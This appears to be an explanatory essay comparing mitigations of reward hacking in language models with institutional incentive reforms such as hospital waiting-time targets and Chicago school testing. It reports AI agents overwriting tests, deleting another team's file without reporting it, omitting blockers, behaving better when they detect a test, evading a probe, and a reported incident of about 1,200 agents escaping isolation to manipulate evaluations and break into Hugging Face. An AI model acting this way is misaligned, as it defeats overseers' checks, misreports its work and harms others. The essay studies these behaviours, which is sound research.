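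In three tasks, this method kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. Accuracy was at least as good as with ordinary training. The idea is that a model learns to cheat partly by representing the task differently, for instance as a test to get past. If that holds on other tasks, developers could use the method without knowing which cheats are possible.

### Penalties, discarding and inoculation on the same tasks

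Results from different studies are hard to compare because the models, tasks and detectors all vary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares penalties, discarding flagged attempts, and inoculation on a single model, Qwen3-4B. The model was trained on the programming task with the overwritable tests and on the medical chat that partly rewards agreeing with the patient. With the best methods, it did about as well as a model trained without the loophole, and cheating did not increase significantly.

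In an early round of the programming experiments, with three runs per method, the trained model cheated 79% of the time without any correction. With a perfect detector, penalizing flagged attempts held cheating at about zero, while discarding them let it rise to 0.9%. The detector did not count it as cheating when a model solved a problem correctly but also overwrote the tests, so those attempts still earned full reward, which sustained the habit of overwriting.

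Inoculation was the least reliable of the three. Some runs ended with little cheating, but in others the model almost fully learned to cheat. The prompt that best prevented cheating also reduced programming performance the most.

Wong and colleagues later compared penalties and discarding again, with ten runs per method. They recommend discarding over penalties when the detector is a probe that reads the model's internal activity, because penalties taught the model to evade the probe. When a second language model judged the answers, discarding had no benefit.

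Improving the detector often mattered more than the choice between the two. When the task was writing biographies, an ordinary judge did not reduce how often the model invented facts. A more capable judge, set to flag more answers and combined with easier training problems, eliminated the invented facts. Similar improvements to a probe lowered the rate of invention by only 9 percentage points.

Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed cheating without affecting performance. Their medical results are a little better than that suggests, since an improved judge reduced agreement with mistaken diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. But they knew exactly what the loophole was, which developers of commercial models often don't.

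### Cheating in released models

Outside tests show that commercial models differ very widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a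 Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The low rates at the top show that a capable agent doesn't have to cheat often. Rates vary widely even within one company, from 8.0% to 62.8% across Google DeepMind's three models. It's unclear from these results which part of training made the difference, because Gray Swan tests only finished models, which may differ in many ways besides their rewards.

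The rates also depend on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan gives them the same score. In one environment designed to tempt models to take a shortcut, Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of attempts. Adding a statement to the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that a low score may partly reflect a model recognising a test.

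Other agents can have an even larger influence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six leading models as agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to look at. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Nobody retrained the models between these conditions, so the whole difference came from the situation.

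Automatic graders can miss cheating too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search long records of agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. Because the model can miss cases, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 gave mixed results. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this fault under the heading "Blocker Deception".

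The drop in improper actions and rise in omissions could be displacement, but only if OpenAI penalised the actions and the penalty caused the omissions. The published comparison is between different models, so it can't show whether that happened or how much of the improvement came from a better reward. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the system card, Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

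OpenAI reduced the omissions in Codex by adding instructions to the prompt, as it had with the goblins. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes other protections, including isolated test environments, safeguards that block some actions, and monitoring. A user may therefore see fewer faults than the model would produce without these measures.

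## The comparison with institutional reform: who draws it and what it claims

Schools, companies and courts also try to change behaviour by changing what they reward. The comparison treats pay, promotion, grades and penalties as the human equivalent of a model's reward. *Doing what gets rewarded* (2014), a short blog post, covers the human side. It recommends looking at what people or institutions get rewarded for when they act badly, because their behaviour won't change until the rewards do.

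The comparison also suggests looking at incentives before blaming anyone. If salespeople mislead customers to earn commission, changing the commission may do more good than hiring new salespeople. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, argues that "reward misspecification" is a better name than "reward hacking", because a model that cheats has found behaviour that its reward scores highly. Blame is a harder question for people. Even if a bad commission scheme explains a salesperson's dishonesty, it may not excuse it, because the salesperson can recognise a dishonest sale and refuse to make it.

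### Two arguments that run in opposite directions

Most writers who draw the comparison apply lessons from institutions to AI. Economists and lawyers have spent decades studying rules that reward the wrong thing, so AI developers may be able to use their explanations and remedies.

A different argument runs from AI to institutions:

1. When developers change a model's reward, its behaviour changes as they intended.
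2. People respond to an institution's incentives much as a model responds to its reward.
3. Therefore, changing the incentives in a badly behaved institution should change its behaviour as the reformers intend.

Few writers, if any, make this argument explicitly, although several come close to it.

The argument from institutions to AI depends less on the comparison being accurate than the argument from AI to institutions does, because developers can test a borrowed idea on models and drop it if it fails. The second argument uses evidence about models to support a conclusion about people, so it fails if people and models respond differently.

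### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published a well-known essay on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward their staff mainly for research.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built a mathematical model of a version of the problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates it with a teacher. A school can easily measure test scores but not creative problem-solving. If it pays for scores, the teacher may spend more time on test practice and less on problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better for the pupils.

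A small invented example shows when this happens. A teacher spends *t* hours a week on test practice and *u* hours on problem-solving, and the school pays a bonus for the improvement in scores from each hour of practice. The teacher chooses the hours that maximise

(6 + bonus) × *t* + 6*u* − ½*t*² − ½*u*² − ½*tu*

The 6 is the satisfaction the teacher gets from teaching an hour of either task. The squared terms make each extra hour of a task more tiring than the last, and the final term makes time spent on one task add to the strain of the other. The last two columns give the value to pupils, counting an hour of test practice as 1 and an hour of problem-solving as either 1 or 3.

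| Bonus | Test practice (hours) | Problem-solving (hours) | Value if problem-solving counts 1 | Value if it counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 for test practice | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 for test practice | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 for each task | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

The bonus for test practice makes the teacher work longer, but it takes one hour away from problem-solving for every two hours it adds to practice. Pupils therefore lose if an hour of problem-solving is worth more than two hours of practice. The school would not see the loss in its figures, because test scores rise either way. Rewarding both tasks is much better, but the school can do that only if it can measure problem-solving.

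Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. Developers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but they have difficulty rewarding it for making room for other drivers. A weaker reward for speed may therefore produce better driving overall.

The trade-off has a different cause in a model, which doesn't get tired. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one behaviour lowers that of others. This is why explanations became rarer in the earlier programming example, even though they took the model no effort.

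The remedy may not carry over so easily either. A fixed salary works in the example because the teacher enjoys teaching and puts in eight hours without a bonus. The nearest equivalent to that motivation in a model is whatever behaviour it learned before reinforcement learning. A weaker reward will help to preserve that behaviour, whether it is good or bad.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts have gaps. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 probably doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

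They find a counterpart in AI for most of the reasons economists give for these gaps:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms is expensive | Engineering a fuller reward is expensive |
| Courts can't verify some of the facts | No known method can train a model on some goals |
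| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to settle disputes | Designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |

They conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A developer who accepts this will put less effort into perfecting a reward and more into limiting the damage from its gaps.

People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and customs fill many of the gaps. Suppose a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round it, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded on the same terms would ignore the vase.

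Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would punish, and to count that against an action when choosing what to do. They don't suggest building in a fixed list of values, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, breaking the vase may be acceptable. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls this ability "normative competence". This competence includes detecting social sanctions, working out which behaviour caused them and adjusting future actions.

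Language models have since learned a lot about such norms from text, but this knowledge doesn't necessarily affect their training. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* points out that any language model asked to judge the break-in would have called it wrong. The program that checked the agents' answers did not use this knowledge.

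Economists sometimes recommend "selling the firm" to a worker, so that the worker benefits from all the firm's results and not just from one measured task. By analogy, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a program that labels photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalised for bad publicity. The risk is that what is good for a firm may be bad for its users. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, later did well in OpenAI's tests partly because users were more likely to come back daily.

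Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) extend the contract comparison to language models in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. They describe a model as implicitly accepting the contract or, if training fails to produce the desired output, rejecting it. The comparison fits less well here, because a model in training cannot choose to refuse the contract as a worker can turn down a job.

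Stańczak and colleagues also present an objection to their own approach, which is that describing the problem as a gap in a contract makes it look like a technical matter between a designer and a model. This description leaves out the political question of who decides what the model should do, when the people the model affects may disagree. They recommend giving those people ways to help decide, which a better reward formula would not do.

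### When the auditor has incentives too

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from the economics of crime. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. Crime doesn't pay if

penalty × chance of being caught > gain from the offence

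Wong, Engels and Nanda derived a rule of the same form for penalising a model's cheating, with an extra term for false alarms. When Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something, they mean only that training makes the behaviour more likely. They do not assume that the model weighs up its options as Becker's offender does.

They add an auditor that also learns from rewards. One model, the solver, answers questions, and the auditor decides whether to check each answer. To illustrate their formula with invented numbers, suppose the solver gains 1 point by misbehaving but loses 4 if caught. The auditor earns 3 points for catching misbehaviour, loses 1 for every check and loses another 1 for checking a good answer. The table gives the rates at which neither model could do better by changing its behaviour.

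| Rewards | Answers checked | Good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 50% |
| Loss if caught doubled to 8 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Auditor's reward for a catch tripled to 9 | 25% | 80% |

Doubling the penalty halves the amount of checking and leaves misbehaviour unchanged. If the solver behaved better, checking would no longer be worth the auditor's effort, and the solver could safely misbehave again. Rewarding the auditor more does reduce misbehaviour. With a fixed detector, by contrast, a heavier penalty can make honesty the better choice for the solver.

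Agarwal and colleagues note that training won't necessarily settle at these rates, so they propose adjusting the rewards during training. They tested this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model for programming. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or abstained, and the other, the auditor, could submit a test intended to expose a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair performed on separate problems.

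The share of attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. In three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards for the pair and one with the solver alone, it stayed around 60%. On a separate programming benchmark, the rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but the solver abstained much more often there and solved fewer problems overall. Agarwal and colleagues also trained only one model with each method. Their main comparison was between adjustable and fixed rewards, so it doesn't test whether heavier penalties weaken checking.

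### Rules and procedures for AI

Besides rewarding and punishing people, institutions divide up responsibilities, hear complaints and set limits on who may do what. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares training on human feedback to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police have to supervise every encounter. Good institutions reduce the need for police by making cooperation more worthwhile than conflict.

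Chai proposes building a model from five modules that compete for computing resources: exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. A module that helped invent a fact contradicting the knowledge module's records would later receive fewer resources. People would choose the modules, set the initial rules of competition and watch for signs of trouble, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources.

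The paper reports no experiments, and Chai presents the design as a complement to training on human feedback. Chai acknowledges that the modules might settle on bland, noncommittal answers because these carry the smallest penalty. Granite answered "I don't know" to every question, which shows that a model can settle on such answers under an ordinary reward.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) doubt that training can be enough for models that act as agents. A model may learn a goal that matched the reward only during training, as the CoinRun agent did. It may also ignore its safety training when that training conflicts with its goal. Even agents that behave well alone may collude with each other, for example by dividing up a market.

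Their proposed remedy applies after training. A "governance graph" specifies who may act, what monitors can see, which actions are penalised and how to record and review evidence. It resembles a human institution more closely than a training reward does, because agents face its rules and sanctions while they work. Models can respond to such conditions without retraining, as Vaid's agents did when they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. A governance graph can therefore also fail if agents learn from each other that its rules are not enforced.

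Much of the evidence that Pierucci and colleagues cite comes from small agents or staged tests of older models. The July 2026 incident is a more realistic case. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and organised attempts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 took part in the break-in at Hugging Face to get information about the evaluation.

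*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* argues that the set-up encouraged the agents to cheat. They appear to have faced an impossible task, because the files they needed were missing, and they had no way to report the problem. Cheating was the only way to earn the reward. The post proposes a right of appeal, under which an agent could stop and submit evidence that a task is impossible or that the checking program is faulty. A separate judge would review the evidence, and people would make the final decision.

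If agents were rewarded for each successful appeal, they would learn to appeal constantly. The post therefore suggests asking each agent to state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and rewarding it for the accuracy of that estimate. Accuracy would be measured with the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used for confidence. Random checks would catch agents that should have appealed but did not.

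The post compares the whole system to a court system and points out two differences. Developers can set every incentive and observe the process much more fully than a court can, but training searches for weaknesses far more intensively than people usually do. The proposal would make cheating harder but not impossible, and no experiment has yet shown that it is useful.

Törnberg is more cautious about borrowing from human institutions, which often rely on lasting identities and reputations. An agent can be copied or replaced, so the threat of a bad reputation may have little effect on it. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them may be little more reliable than one agent's judgement. Törnberg proposes seven principles, including independent judgement, a right to challenge decisions and human control over goals, but treats them as hypotheses.

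For example, a journal for AI researchers might require them to review other papers before publishing their own. This would produce more reviews but could also encourage superficial ones. Törnberg proposes testing such rules on groups of agents that use the same models and differ only in their rules. Törnberg runs a journal where these tests could be run, but the paper reports no results from it.

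### Exams, benchmarks and who has to change them

The comparison is closest when the same scoring rule applies to people and models. For example, Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, as some exams already do.

An exam board can introduce such a penalty by itself, and everyone who takes its exam will face it. No single body controls AI benchmarks. Many organisations write them, others publish rankings based on them, and developers and customers compare models on several of them.

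Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and guesses the other 40, getting a quarter of them right, so it scores 70. A second model knows the same 60 answers and abstains on the rest, scoring 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first model's score drops to 40 and the second's stays at 60. The table shows their average scores over ten such benchmarks as more of them use the penalty.

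| Benchmarks with a penalty | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 67 | 60 |
| 3 | 61 | 60 |
| 4 | 58 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 |

The model that guesses stays ahead until four benchmarks have changed, so the first organisations to adopt the penalty would not affect which model ranks higher overall. A developer that trained its model to abstain before that point would fall in the rankings. A developer can change its own training reward at any time, but the rankings will favour guesses until several independent organisations change their rules. Getting them to do so is itself an institutional reform.

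### Arguing from models to institutions

Some writers apply ideas about AI to institutions. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, borrows the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" and treats profit as their reward function. Executives are supposed to restrain the corporation, but it pays them in stock options, so they also benefit from the pursuit of profit. O'Reilly argues that environmental and social aims will remain an afterthought until the main objective changes. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *corporations as paperclip profit maximizers*, also proposes changing corporate incentives.

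O'Reilly's evidence comes from the behaviour of corporations, such as Purdue Pharma's marketing of the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive. The essay uses AI to describe the problem and cites no experiment in which a new reward improved a model. Its case for reform therefore doesn't rely on the first premise of the argument from AI to institutions.

The term "reverse alignment" is less close to that argument than it sounds. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* defines it as redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. It calls for reform because AI is arriving, not because models respond well to new rewards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly calls for aligning AI systems at the same time as the institutions that shape them.

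RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* reports on a public discussion with six of the Noema article's authors. One of them, O'Reilly, pointed to backpropagation, which calculates how much each of a network's weights contributed to an error. He suggested that organisations like those that license music could pay people for their contributions to AI in a similar way. His suggestion borrows a method for dividing up credit from AI training, but it doesn't infer from models' behaviour how people would respond to the payments.

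Anyone making the full argument would have to weaken its first premise, because changing a model's reward often corrects a fault only partly or moves it elsewhere. If people responded the same way, reformers should expect similar results.

The second premise is harder to defend. The same equation can describe an offender who fears punishment and a model whose weights change after a penalty without the two processes being alike. People can read a new rule before it takes effect, discuss how to get round it, leave the institution or campaign to have the rule withdrawn. They also care about things the institution doesn't reward.

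The argument also leaves out how reformers would get the new incentives adopted. A developer can change a reward by editing a program, but reformers often need the agreement of people who benefit from the old rules. Purdue, for example, lobbied regulators to limit the warnings they gave doctors about OxyContin.

Experiments on models could still suggest ideas to reformers. As Törnberg points out, human institutions differ in their members, resources and history as well as their rules, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one rule. With AI agents, researchers can keep everything else the same. But a rule that works on agents might not work on people, so it would still need testing on them. Törnberg wants to test human rules on agents for the same reason.

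## Testing the comparison against real reforms

Researchers have measured what happened when some institutions changed what they reward. Well-studied cases include a new way of accepting scientific papers, waiting-time targets for English hospitals and high-stakes tests in Chicago's schools. These studies give direct evidence of how people respond to new incentives, so they show how closely institutions resemble models in training.

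### Accepting papers before the results are known

Scientists need publications to build a career, and journals prefer papers whose results support the hypothesis. This encourages researchers to leave failed studies unpublished, or to try several analyses until one supports the hypothesis. With a registered report, the journal reviews the question and the planned methods before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

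If the old rewards were inflating the number of positive results, registered reports should contain fewer. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of standard papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives the sample sizes as 71 registered reports and 152 standard papers.

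Some of this difference may come from selection, because researchers choose which format to use. They may use registered reports for riskier ideas and for attempts to repeat findings they doubt, and keep safer hypotheses for standard papers. The standard papers in the 2021 study were also a random sample, not matched to the registered reports by journal or topic.

O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard papers from the same journal and period, with topics and designs as similar as possible. On average, registered reports found full or partial support for 46% of their hypotheses and standard papers for 78%. The gap is 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in the earlier study. Better matching may partly explain the smaller gap, but O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis in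 a paper, not just the first. Matching can't show why researchers chose one format over the other, so the effect of the format itself remains uncertain.

Nobody knows how many of the hypotheses were true, so the 46% is not a residual rate. The usual rate of supported hypotheses also varies between fields. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that 55.5% of papers with a hypothesis supported it, although only 10% of all the papers had registered a plan in advance.

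*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a test in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity, which critics might expect the format to reduce. O'Mahony had predicted that registered reports would state their hypotheses more clearly, but the average share of clearly identifiable hypotheses was 69% in registered reports and 68% in standard papers.

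### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In 2000, the English government announced limits on how long patients could wait for non-emergency hospital treatment. The limit was to be 18 months by March 2001 and fall in stages to six months by December 2005. The government published each hospital's results. Managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs, while successful ones gained more freedom. The limit reached 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*.

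Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt this regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared how waits changed in the two countries. They estimated that the targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days.

These figures measure the change in England relative to Scotland. The study's regression coefficients imply the following changes within each country between 1997–99 and 2000–04:

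| | England | Scotland | Difference (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | −4 days | +8 days | −13 days |
| 90th percentile | −21 days | +34 days | −55 days |

Most of the estimated benefit is therefore an increase in waits that England avoided. This assumes that English waits would otherwise have grown as Scottish ones did. Trends in Wales and Northern Ireland were similar to Scotland's, which makes the assumption more plausible.

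In a companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) measured the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six, nine or twelve months. England improved relative to Scotland in both the published and unpublished data, but the size of its advantage differed between the two.

Hospitals did not appear to achieve this by neglecting other patients. Non-emergency admissions rose by about 11% relative to Scotland, emergency admissions did not change significantly, and death rates did not get worse. But the researchers found that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could suspend a patient who was not ready for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove the patient from the list. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage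 point, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by about 2.5%, while admissions rose by just under 1%.

Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed anyone's health. But their measures covered only patients treated in hospitals, so they would have missed anyone who lost a place on the list and never had the operation.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes more serious gaming under the wider system of health targets. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and this is probably an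 underestimate.

The government never systematically audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real.

### High-stakes tests in Chicago

In 1996, Chicago's public schools attached consequences to a maths and reading test that pupils already took. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score to move up. Those who failed went to summer school and retook the test. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs if results did not improve.

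In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) compared Chicago's scores after the reform with the city's earlier trend and with scores in other Midwestern cities. By 2000, maths scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the earlier trend predicted, and reading scores about 0.2 higher. Scores in the other cities had stayed roughly flat. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, a summary for Education Next, Jacob wrote that the maths gain was about a quarter of the normal difference between one grade and the next.

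The gains were uneven. The share of correct answers rose by about 7 percentage points on number concepts and computation, which the test emphasised, but by only 4.3 points on problem-solving. Scores in science and social studies, which did not count, rose more slowly than those in maths and reading. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which exempted many of them from the test, and held back more pupils in grades where the new promotion rule did not apply.

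Some teachers or pupils cheated. Jacob cites a 2002 study he wrote with Steven Levitt, which found that classroom cheating rose substantially under the new policy but could explain only a tiny part of the higher scores.

It is harder to tell how much more the pupils had learned. Chicago's pupils also took a state test that carried no consequences. Their scores on it were already improving before 1996 and continued to improve afterwards, but mostly no faster. This could mean schools were teaching to the city's test. However, the two tests covered different skills, and pupils may have stopped trying on the state test because it no longer seemed to matter.

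In a later national study, *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz found less narrowing. They examined No Child Left Behind, the 2002 law that extended test-based accountability across the United States. Rules differed between states, so they could compare similar schools that faced different risks of punishment. Pressure had positive or neutral effects on achievement in reading, maths and science. It also made teachers feel less secure in their jobs and moved time from whole-class teaching to specialist teachers in the subjects that counted.

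### How the results compare with those from models

After each reform, the measured behaviour moved in the intended direction, as it did in most of the experiments that rewarded models for abstaining. The evidence that the reform caused the change is stronger for the hospitals and schools than for registered reports, because researchers could compare the hospitals and schools with similar ones under the old rules.

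The residual rate depends heavily on who measures it. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients in English emergency departments spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported this, which makes the residual rate 4% by one measure and 23% by the other. Ward and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in their number puzzle, where the detector would have caught no cheating although the model cheated in about a quarter of its attempts.

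The eye clinic is a clear case of displacement. The hospital treated follow-up appointments much as the model in the puzzle treated the cheats its detector could not see. But the stable emergency admissions and death rates show that displacement is not inevitable. Some of the improved penalties that Wong and colleagues tested did not cause it either. In Chicago, science scores still rose, so the policy may have slowed progress in science without reversing it.

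Comparing speeds is harder, because a model changes through training steps, which have no fixed equivalent in school years or hospital budgets. In calendar time, the longest English waits and Chicago's test scores both improved within about a year of the new rules, and Chicago's gains kept growing for three more years. Registered reports spread slowly, reaching just over 300 journals in eight years. OpenAI took more than three months to release a model trained with a reward against sycophancy.

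### People can prepare for a new rule

People can plan ahead for a rule, which a model in training usually can't. When the government measured emergency department waits over a set period, doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that period.

People may also produce less than they could to keep future targets low. Suppose a factory manager has a target of 100 units and could make 125. If the planners base next year's target on this year's output, the manager does better by making 105, because making 125 would lead to a much harder target next year. Bevan and Hood report that this was a chronic problem in Soviet industry, and that researchers found a similar effect in British health service cost targets in the 1990s.

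The group average in GRPO also rises as a model improves. But the update uses only the current attempts, so it doesn't reward the model for doing worse now to make later comparisons easier.

Propper and colleagues suggest that announcing stricter limits years ahead may have encouraged hospitals to reorganise properly instead of finding quick fixes. Hospitals did not prepare fully, though, since the share of patients at risk of exceeding the limit jumped each time the limit was tightened. The researchers also suggest that the targets may have given staff a shared mission, because most of society saw long waits as a problem, and that extra money probably made change easier. The penalties may therefore not explain all of the improvement.

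A rule may change people's behaviour without changing what they value, even if they neither resist it nor leave, so a manager can drop a tactic as soon as the target disappears. Training, however, changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour, so a habit can outlast the reward that encouraged it, as the goblins did.

Gaming can spread between people even if the incentives stay the same. Bevan and Hood argue that honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage when others game the targets, and some then start gaming too. Vaid's AI agents, without any retraining, did something similar when they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. People and models therefore differ less once a model is in use and can observe how others behave.

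### Developers can go back and try again

A reform's effects on people can be harder to reverse than a change to a model. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. Repealing a government target can't restore the sight of patients who lost it after missing appointments, and no later change of policy could give back the school year that about 20% of Chicago's third-graders had to start repeating in the autumn of 1997.

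Developers can also train the same starting model twice and change only the reward, as Wei and colleagues did. Chicago could not send the same children through the same school years again under the old rules, so Jacob had to estimate what would have happened from earlier trends and other cities. Reformers can sometimes try a rule in a few places first, but those places will always differ from the rest in other ways.

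This advantage matters only if developers use it. OpenAI did not report a comparison run for either the flattery or the goblins, and its evidence about their causes is in some ways weaker than the evidence about English waiting times.

### Reformers need other people's consent

Bielski, writing for RealClearInvestigations in January 2026, describes efforts to stop universities from judging researchers by how many papers they publish and how prestigious the journals are. The senior academics who have to approve a change often succeeded under the old system. At the University of Maryland, the psychologist Michael Dougherty spent five years persuading one department of 27 academics to adopt new criteria. Other departments told reformers they would wait until their competitors had changed.

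Reform moved faster in Britain, where major funders made it a condition of grants or rewarded research for its wider benefits. But nobody has yet tested whether the new criteria produce better research. Bielski quotes Alex Rushforth, a researcher at Leiden University, who warns against assuming that new incentives will lead to a different kind of research.

Even after people accept a new rule, other rules and customs may weaken it. Bednar, Faguet and Page (2025), in *Three Models of Institutional Incongruity*, distinguish a reform's direct effect on its target from its effects on the wider system. The direct effect is easier to predict, but changes elsewhere can reduce or cancel it as people adapt, so a reform may work at first and then become less effective.

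One of their examples is Rwanda's switch to English as its official language. The government said this would improve education and trade. By their account, the government's real aim was to weaken French-speaking elites, and it did little to prepare teachers who spoke French. Literacy fell, and fewer children went on to secondary school, while English speakers took jobs that French speakers had left. A reform's official purpose can therefore differ from what its designers are trying to achieve.

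Bednar and colleagues support their argument with theoretical models and case studies, which show how reforms can fail but not how often they do. Interactions also cause problems in AI training, where OpenAI found that changes that had looked beneficial separately may have produced flattery together. But a developer controls all the reward signals and can test them together before release, whereas a school reformer has little control over housing, family income or the job market, which may all affect the result.

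### If models learn to reason about reward

Reward normally changes a model's behaviour without the model wanting the reward. A defender of the comparison could reply that models may become more like people in this respect, because a model that understood how its work was graded could plan to score well, as a hospital manager does.

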